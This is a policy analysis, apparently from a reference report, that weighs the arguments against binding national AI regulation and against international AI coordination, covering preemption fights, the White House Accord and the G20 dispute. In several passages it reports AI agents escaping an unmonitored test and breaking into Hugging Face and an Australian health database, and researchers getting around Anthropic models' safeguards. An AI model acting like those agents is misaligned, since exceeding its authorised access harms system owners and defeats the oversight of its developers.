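Other agreements that started weak have stayed weak. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century. The 1992 climate convention followed much the same approach as the ozone agreements, yet global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

The gradual approach is most convincing for steps that produce something a stricter agreement could use, such as trained inspectors, a register of data centers or a tested way to report incidents. A declaration that humans must control AI produces none of these. The Manchester Compact could be such a step if its members set a date for starting incident reports and adopted the Montreal Protocol's rule for tightening limits by vote, but Burnham's four guardrails include neither the date nor the rule.

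Countries can also negotiate abroad and regulate at home at the same time. Britain plans to put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, it could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. A British law requiring London-based Google DeepMind to report serious incidents would not need any other country's consent, and it would give Britain a working system to show other governments in 2027.

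## Opposing binding national regulation

Many people who expect AI to become very powerful still oppose binding rules for its developers, but for different reasons. An investor who expects AI to cure cancer and a civil libertarian who fears government control of software can oppose the same bill, yet different evidence would change their minds.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, wants new technology to be legal by default. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that courts, regulators and competitors can deal with other problems as they appear.

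Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, and a year later the Clinton administration said private companies should lead the growth of online commerce. American companies came to dominate the industry. A licensing office in 1997 would have demanded proof that social networks or video streaming were safe and useful, which could only come from letting people use them.

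Europe's weaker record has other causes too, including less venture capital and a market divided by language. The more important objection is that Thierer's approach depends on people being able to notice, trace and repair harms. They can do this with most online fraud, but might not be able to if they lost control of a powerful AI system. Thierer's own rule makes an exception for serious harm, so someone could accept it and still support strict rules for the few models that might cause a catastrophe.

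### Accelerationism

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His views overlap heavily with effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its supporters want technology and the economy to grow as fast as possible, and they trust competition more than central control to correct mistakes.

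Andreessen's argument is strongest on how officials behave. If a regulator approves a drug that kills 100 patients, newspapers print the patients' names, but if it holds back a drug that would have saved 10,000, nobody can identify the people who died without it. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, and an AI regulator would probably have the same reason.

But the manifesto includes the deaths that delaying AI would cause and omits those it might prevent. Which number is larger depends on how risky AI is and how much safer it becomes during the delay.

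### Rules written too early

Opponents of binding AI regulation argue that laws written for one form of a technology can suit later forms badly. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag. Lawmakers had heavy steam engines in mind, but the rule also held back the first motor cars until 1896. Critics see the same problem in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, based its rules on how people use AI and had none for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to add rules for the models behind it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

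Waiting to regulate also carries risks. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): while a technology is easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. Lawmakers can limit the damage from early mistakes by giving a law an expiry date, letting an agency update its thresholds, or choosing duties that don't depend on technical details. For example, a requirement to report serious incidents will make sense however the next models work, whereas a list of approved training methods could be out of date within a year.

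### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American trucking is a standard example. From 1935 to 1980 a federal commission limited which companies could enter the business, which protected existing firms and kept prices high.

Regulatory capture is likely in AI because a few companies know far more about frontier models than any official does, and regulators will often hire from them. Andreessen adds that sincere campaigners can help companies with selfish motives. He borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's comparison to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. David Sacks made a similar charge against the companies that endorsed pacing.

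Even rules written in good faith can favor large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a law requires each company to employ 50 specialists at $500,000 a year each, or $25 million in total. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 5 percent for one that takes in $500 million, while a startup with $10 million in revenue could not pay it.

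The usual solution is to exempt small companies, as California does by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Some companies stay small to avoid such rules, but this matters less at the AI frontier, where a company is unlikely to give up rapid growth to save $25 million. Capture is therefore a better argument about how to write a law than about whether to have one. For example, a requirement that leading companies publish their test results is hard to explain as a favor to them.

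### Whether existing law is enough

Fraud, discrimination and the sale of dangerous products are illegal whether or not someone uses AI. In 2023 the head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Courts have applied existing rules to AI without much difficulty. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Andreessen Horowitz wants to build on such laws by punishing harmful uses of AI rather than regulating its development.

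Existing law works when there is a victim, a culprit and a harm small enough to compensate, so it covers most everyday uses of AI well. The Hugging Face attack shows a gap. The main US hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. OpenAI's agents entered without authorization, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence. Existing law also gives officials little insight into what happens inside a lab, and no way to learn what a company has found in its own tests.

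### Keeping power over AI out of the state's hands

A government that can refuse permission for a model can bargain over what the model outputs and whom it serves. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, develop this worry in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more extraordinary an intervention is, the more justification it needs.

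Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing officials a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to keep expanding because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. A government that began by licensing a few models might end up restricting open-weight models and even the movement of researchers. They also cite the US Defense Department's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which came after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

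The Anthropic case also supports the other side, because officials acted against the company without any AI safety law. Blocking new legislation would leave the powers they used in place. As with export controls, a statute could limit officials more than the present system does, but only if judges will overrule claims about national security. The worry about state power is most convincing against broad licensing and much less so against disclosure rules, which don't give officials a permit they can withhold.

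### AI as normal technology

Unlike all of these arguments, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) calls the tradeoff between regulation and innovation false. They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting those products, and they expect the last two steps to be slow. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Similarly, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving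 cars took more than two decades, whereas a program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should aim for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than "nonproliferation", which tries to limit powerful AI to a few actors. They expect open models to match the frontier within months, so restrictions would only briefly delay access. In their view, restrictions also leave everyone dependent on a few models, and a single leak or a cheaper training method could make the restrictions ineffective. By contrast, a resilience measure such as having laboratories check orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

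| They support | They oppose or doubt |
|---|---|
| Transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems | Licenses to build or distribute powerful models |
| Compulsory reporting of harmful incidents | Bans on open-weight models |
| Protection for whistleblowers and independent safety researchers | Export controls as a way to stop misuse |
| Audits of AI companies | Fixed categories such as "high-risk" industries |
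| Public money for defending hospitals, schools and power grids | Policy based on estimates of the chance of extinction |

One objection to binding national regulation concerns how the rules are designed. A rule that treats all insurance software as high-risk puts the same burden on an insurer that uses AI to decide claims as on one that uses it only to read text from scanned forms.

#### The missing quadrant

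In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded a nonprofit called STABL with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing jobs and institutions take only the obstacles seriously. STABL wants to do both. Its founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for serious institutional reform.

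In their example from medicine, if AI finds promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, the next task is to speed up testing. This also weakens Andreessen's argument that slowing AI leads to deaths. When compounds are already waiting for trials, releasing a model three months later would delay few cures, and speeding up trials would save more people than speeding up AI.

The view depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement happens. In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. The evidence since then is mixed. METR's finding that AI has sped up AI research counts against a gradual path. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI is improving fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had agents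 carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A company could still speed up its AI research greatly by automating the parts that are easy to check, which include much of the coding and experimentation behind new models.

Slow adoption also does little to limit accidents and attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change. But in their 2025 essay they assumed that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than from developing it. The Hugging Face attack contradicts this, because most of the agents ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI had adopted.

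Resilience helped there, since Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intruders, but it did not address the unmonitored test that let them out. Resilience also needs money and coordination from many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government handles badly. Their view is compatible with adding a containment requirement for frontier labs, which would be far less intrusive than the licenses they oppose.

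### Evidence on what regulation costs innovation

No study has yet measured how a frontier safety law affects innovation. The closest AI evidence is about access to a product: David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers after Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023. There is better evidence on other kinds of regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) and *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson and colleagues, 2023) examine the EU's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2023) examines French labor rules. Sam Peltzman published the classic study of drug regulation in 1973.

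| Rule | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries | Experienced programmers did less routine work; beginners' output briefly rose |
| GDPR, effect on apps | 4.1 million Google Play apps, 2016–2019 | About a third of apps left the store; the number of new ones fell by half |
| GDPR, effect on competition | Outside technology suppliers used by over 27,000 websites | Use of suppliers fell 15 percent in a week; market concentration rose 17 percent |
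| French rules that start at 50 employees | Firms just below and above the threshold | National innovation 5 to 6 percent lower, by the researchers' model |
| 1962 US law requiring proof that drugs work | New drugs per year before and after | A fall from about 40 to about 16 |

The GDPR results are the strongest evidence that a well-meant law can reduce innovation and help large companies, since Google's and Facebook's services gained market share. But GDPR applied to nearly everyone who handled personal data, including hobbyists with a single app, while frontier AI laws cover perhaps a dozen rich companies. GDPR's effect on competition also faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where regulators were most active.

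The drug law is closer to licensing, because companies had to satisfy an official before selling anything. But the fall from 40 to 16 overstates its effect. A later comparison found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless. When officials reviewed more than 3,400 older products under the new standard, they found about 1,050 ineffective.

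Drug trials take years, while most proposed reviews of AI models would take weeks. A 30-day review would also delay each model once without slowing the rate of progress, so the public would get each model about a month later. Review would do much more harm if approvals piled up, or if companies avoided whole lines of research because they expected a refusal, and the drug evidence is a serious warning about licensing systems with those effects.

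It has little bearing on disclosure laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and AI progress sped up during the year. Progress might have been faster without the law, but any slowdown it caused was too small to see.

Forecasts can exaggerate the economic cost of regulation. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. The researchers whose cost figures it used objected that the highest costs applied only to companies that were doing none of what the law required.

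### Preemption

People who oppose regulation often want one federal law to replace state laws, because a company that sells the same model everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Opponents also object on democratic grounds that a California law can shape a product used in Ohio, where nobody voted for California's legislators.

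Whether preemption makes sense depends on what replaces the state laws. The first major attempt, a provision in the budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Senators tried to save the provision by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors and child-safety groups had opposed it alongside Democrats.

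President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He created the task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept them. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, not an executive order, so companies still had to comply.

The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while leaving states free to regulate their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have blocked California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. In exchange, it would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with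 federal versions that state attorneys general could enforce.

Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States could not write new rules for developing AI models during the three-year freeze. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would use about 125 times as much compute at the end of the freeze as at the start.

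Supporters of preemption have since lost ground. No federal law overrides the state laws on frontier AI, and the three leading proposals in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in force. The case for a single standard is still reasonable, but differing state laws are less of a problem for frontier developers than for companies that use AI in hiring or lending. The frontier laws in California and New York are similar enough that one compliance program can meet most of the requirements of both.

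### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration's main alternative to legislation is a set of voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

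The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check alignment and block cyberattacks. A dedicated team will run these controls, an outside auditor will test them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee both. The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

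| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

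The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration's AI task force followed up in October by telling the labs to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC can sue companies that mislead customers, so a broken public promise could in principle have legal consequences.

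Voluntary promises do have advantages. Six rivals agreed to this one while Congress was still drafting bills, and they can revise it as they learn. Meta and SpaceX have also committed, with December deadlines, to outside audits that no US law requires of them.

The weaknesses are larger. Auditors have no deadline, and each company sets its own minimum standards. Deutscher notes that the six companies already had several of the measures in place, and that such safeguards don't always work. An internal team and a board committee help only if executives listen to them. Basu adds that on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

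The eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, including Bommasani, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was just over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell, and they would have the same problem with an audit that a company need not publish.

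The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and the White House has considered giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Sacks will have a better argument against new laws if the first audits are thorough and public, but if companies miss the deadlines without consequences, there will be a stronger case for the bills the Accord was supposed to make unnecessary.

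### Political spending

Opponents of state regulation raised far more money early in the 2026 election campaign than supporters of stronger safeguards. Much of it went to super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | What it wants | Main donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A single national framework instead of state rules | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count |
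| Meta's super PACs | State politicians who favor the AI industry | Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 |
| Public First Action | Stronger AI safeguards, and no preemption without them | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 |

In these early figures, the opponents' total is more than nine times the other side's, though totals for the whole campaign may differ. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Companies also lobby directly. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

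The donations complicate the argument about regulatory capture. If safety rules mainly protected large companies, Meta would have little reason to pay for a campaign against them. But Anthropic funded the side that wants rules its smaller rivals may find harder to meet, so both sides have a commercial interest. Some donors are hard to place. Brockman, one of Leading the Future's largest backers in 2025, signed the Accord in September 2026 and two months later joined Sam Altman in proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes.

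## Rejecting international coordination

The Trump administration works with dozens of countries on AI but refuses to give any international body authority over how people develop or use it. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). The same year, the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that controlling AI through the UN would be "counterproductive", though it remained willing to work with other countries on innovation.

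"Global governance" can mean anything from a world regulator that blocks models to an agreement on how to report accidents, and US officials seldom say which they mean.

### How the US position developed

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What the US opposed | What it offered instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vice President J.D. Vance, Paris AI summit | Heavy regulation, and the summit's declaration | International rules that encourage AI |
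| September 2025 | Kratsios, UN Security Council | Control of AI by international bodies | Cooperation among like-minded countries |
| February 2026 | Kratsios, summit in New Delhi | All global governance of AI | American AI exports, with financing for poorer countries |
| June 2026 | Jacob Helberg and Christopher Landau of the State Department | Oversight through the UN or China's new AI organization | The Declaration on AI Opportunity |
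| September 2026 | A White House official, before a G20 ministers' meeting | New institutions for governing AI | No substitute reported |
| September 2026 | President Trump, UN General Assembly | A "globalist scheme" to control AI | Monitoring by the US Justice Department |

The US refusal has become broader. In Paris, Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, but also said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI. A year later, Kratsios (2026) rejected global governance altogether in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, saying AI governance "must be local". By September, the United States was asking the G20 not to create any new AI institutions, according to Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. The objection now extends even to bodies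 that, like the G20, cannot force a country to do anything.

### Five arguments against coordination

US officials rarely explain their reasoning in full. The table lists the main arguments, reconstructed from their speeches and from other critics of global rules.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead | The US is ahead. Shared control would let rivals slow it down. | The leader loses by sharing control. | Shared limits on capability |
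| Cheating | Rivals would break the rules in secret, while the US obeyed them. | An agreement would help the rivals. | Limits that nobody can check |
| Sovereignty and censorship | Voters cannot remove the officials of a world body. Authoritarian states would use it to restrict speech. | Each country should write its own rules. | Binding rules from a world body, especially on content |
| World government | Only an extremely powerful body could control AI everywhere, and nobody could restrain it. | Central control is itself dangerous. | A global body that can enforce its own decisions |
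| Exaggerated risk | Coordination is worthwhile only against a serious danger, and the warnings of catastrophe are speculation. | Coordination costs more than it achieves. | Nearly every agreement meant to prevent catastrophe |

Only the last argument comes close to ruling out every agreement on catastrophic risk. Even someone who accepts it could support joint work against ordinary crime, such as deepfake fraud.

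#### The lead

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). How much a country should give up to avoid catastrophe depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a government values leading the world in AI at 100, sharing control at 80 and a catastrophe at 0. If racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and shared control a 2 percent risk, racing has an expected value of 90 and sharing has one of 78.4, so the government should race. If the risk from racing is 25 percent, its expected value falls to 75 and sharing is better.

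A lead in AI protects the United States from China's systems, but it does not help if an American company loses control of its own model. The argument is therefore much weaker for someone who thinks the main danger comes from the AI system rather than from China.

The argument also does little to rule out narrow agreements. In the same example, an agreement that took 5 points from the United States and lowered the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent would be worth 91.2, slightly more than racing. A limit that kept both countries at their present level would preserve the American lead, which is one reason China might refuse it.

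Defenders of this position can answer that a strong lead would let the United States set safety terms later, and that narrow agreements tend to expand. The first argument works only if the US government plans to set those terms. Amodei wants it to, but Trump told the UN he would not "stifle growth" in AI. The second is a reason to give an agreement an expiry date, or to require a new vote before it expands.

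#### Cheating

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program shows how much a government can hide when a treaty has no inspectors. But the argument that governments can cheat in secret fails where other countries can check compliance. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar that violated a 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Moscow denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

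A huge data center is similarly hard to hide, while research on algorithms is much easier to conceal. Some agreements also offer little reward for cheating. For example, neither the United States nor China gains much by letting terrorists use its companies' models to design a pathogen. Amodei put that kind of agreement first in his proposals to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

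Defenders of the US position can reply that no available system for monitoring chips would stop a determined state from cheating, and that American courts and reporters would probably expose US violations sooner than anyone exposed China's. These problems are a good reason not to sign strict limits today, but also a reason to start testing inspection methods with China, which would not require either country to accept a limit.

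#### Sovereignty and censorship

Trump complained to the General Assembly about "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected". Helberg has promised to resist foreign censorship and burdensome rules that reach beyond a country's borders, New India Abroad reports. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration objects to international codes of conduct that promote values at odds with American ones and says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

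The fear of censorship has some basis. China's rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a UN body that decided what models may output would include governments that jail their critics. The United States has faced this problem before. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 governments signed new telecommunications rules, but the United States and more than 50 other countries refused, partly because they feared the rules would help governments control the internet.

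That is a strong case against international rules on what AI outputs. It has little bearing on rules requiring developers to seal their test environments or report escaped agents, since neither restricts speech. The point about accountability is also weaker against treaties, because a treaty binds the United States only if it joins, and the Senate normally has to approve by a two-thirds vote. Defenders can fairly answer that a technical agency might later expand into regulating content, so an agreement should define its subject narrowly.

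Sovereignty can also be a reason to coordinate. On the day of the Security Council meeting, the Australian prime minister announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australians don't elect the American officials who decide how OpenAI must test its agents. If every country regulates only its own companies, Australia has no say over a risk to its own government's data.

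Staying out also makes it harder for the administration to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, since China can gain influence in them as the United States withdraws. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the Action Plan calls for countering that influence, while Kratsios wants to minimize the role of those bodies.

#### World government

Kratsios said in New Delhi that obsession with risk becomes an excuse for centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". The investor Peter Thiel has warned that fear of AI and other catastrophes could lead people to accept a totalitarian world state, which he considers a greater danger than the catastrophes.

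The economist Bryan Caplan gave a more systematic version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have had to compete with freer countries, and their citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no competitors, and its citizens would have nowhere to escape to, so it might last much longer than earlier dictatorships.

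These objections are serious when applied to a global authority that owns the most powerful AI or commands its own police, but they apply much less to an agency like the IAEA, which has no army and can inspect only what countries let it see. Defenders answer that an agency too weak to threaten anyone couldn't stop a dangerous project either. That is true of a worldwide ban, whose supporters would accept military strikes as a last resort, but countries can exchange incident reports without anyone using force.

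Supporters of a ban point out that unrestricted competition could also lead to tyranny if one company or government won the race and kept control of its superintelligence.

#### Exaggerated risk

Trump says that the people who warn about AI are the same ones who claimed global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces that claim to a 2018 UN report, which gave 12 years as the time until warming passed an agreed limit and did not predict that everyone would die. The world has kept warming since. Even if climate scientists had been wrong, that would not show whether developers can control AI.

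Kratsios made a broader version of the argument in 2025, when he called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The best argument for this view is that forecasts of extinction rest on theory and nobody can measure the probability. But countries can justify the weaker agreements without such forecasts. AI agents have already broken into systems in other countries, which is reason enough to agree on how to report such attacks.

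Defenders can reply that the harm so far has been small and that countries can deal with it through existing cooperation on cybercrime. This cooperation may be enough for isolated attacks, although the police usually look for a human culprit. It would be too slow if a large group of agents spread across borders faster than investigators could exchange formal requests.

The administration's policies also don't fit this argument well. It has used export licenses to restrict two Anthropic models after researchers got around their safeguards, and the voluntary White House Accord calls for companies to check alignment. Officials evidently think some of the risk is real, though Trump dismisses it in speeches.

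### What the United States does with other countries

The main American project for international cooperation on AI is Pax Silica, an alliance on its supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. According to ITIF (2026), seven countries founded it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026. Supporters see it as a new kind of diplomacy. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that both Israel and Qatar joined, and argues that AI is achieving what decades of older diplomacy could not. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* summarizes critics' objections that the alliance is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

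The alliance's second summit, on 25 June, produced the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries signed. Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the same event, Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "myth" of global AI governance at the UN. But Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that signatories committed to "pro-innovation AI regulation", joint research and cooperation on chip supplies. This is an international agreement about regulation, even if the regulation is light, so the United States does coordinate AI policy with other countries when it chooses the partners and the policy favors growth.

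Helberg has not ruled out joint work on safety. Earlier in June he said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, although the administration had not decided.

American statements and actions differ more on China. The two governments agreed in September to set up an incident hotline. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But in November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

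These deals are bilateral, made between two governments, and either can stop cooperating when it likes. They fit a government that objects mainly to multilateral control, in which many countries set common rules through a shared institution. Trump's remarks about China make even this cooperation look fragile, because it depends on a president who publicly doubts it is needed.

### Who rejects every kind of coordination

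Few prominent people reject all international coordination on AI. Libertarians and accelerationists come closest, because they distrust any agreement that would let governments slow the technology. A strict libertarian could argue that every AI agreement between governments gives officials another reason to watch and restrict private research.

Adam Thierer, a defender of permissionless innovation, argued in a 2023 study of existential risk and global governance against a global AI regulator and worldwide limits on computing as unworkable and dangerous. He still supported voluntary standards, and he wants countries, developers and professional bodies to keep talking and working together.

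Many open-source developers have a practical reason to oppose treaties that would outlaw open-weight models. But open-source software depends on people in many countries working on the same code and agreeing on technical standards. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, one of the best-known advocates of open AI, accepted an invitation to address the Security Council. He and the other three invited speakers said that fast progress in AI brings risks and regulatory challenges, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026).

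Rejecting all international coordination would be hard to defend. It would mean, for example, that the United States should not warn another country that American AI agents were attacking its hospitals. Someone might still oppose a permanent agency for such warnings without rejecting coordination itself.

### How other governments responded

Most governments now want at least to discuss AI at the UN. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. Secretary-General Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Macron said countries must be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on a few private companies.

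Before the debate, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports, though, that China accepts oversight within the UN framework. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) describes the administration and its allies as nearly alone in wanting American AI to speed up without government ground rules.

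The United States is less isolated in favoring national control of AI. Shang and Tan report that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each country should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Russia and the United States have different motives, but both positions would leave the UN with little power over AI.

Many governments see no contradiction between joining Pax Silica, the American alliance, and supporting stricter AI rules. Finland and Norway led the September declaration on human control of AI, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists both as members. The EU joined in June and kept its AI Act. Britain helped to found the alliance and now wants the Manchester Compact. These governments want American chips and investment but have not accepted the American view of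 regulation in return.

#### The G20 dispute

The United States, which leads the G20 in 2026, asked that no new AI institutions be created just before technology ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended the meeting in person. Canada had signaled it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers then adopted a consensus statement on AI, research, intellectual property, workforce skills and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026).

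The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but the program gives little sign that they will create an oversight body. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists support for "super intelligence and digital innovation" under the summit's technology theme.

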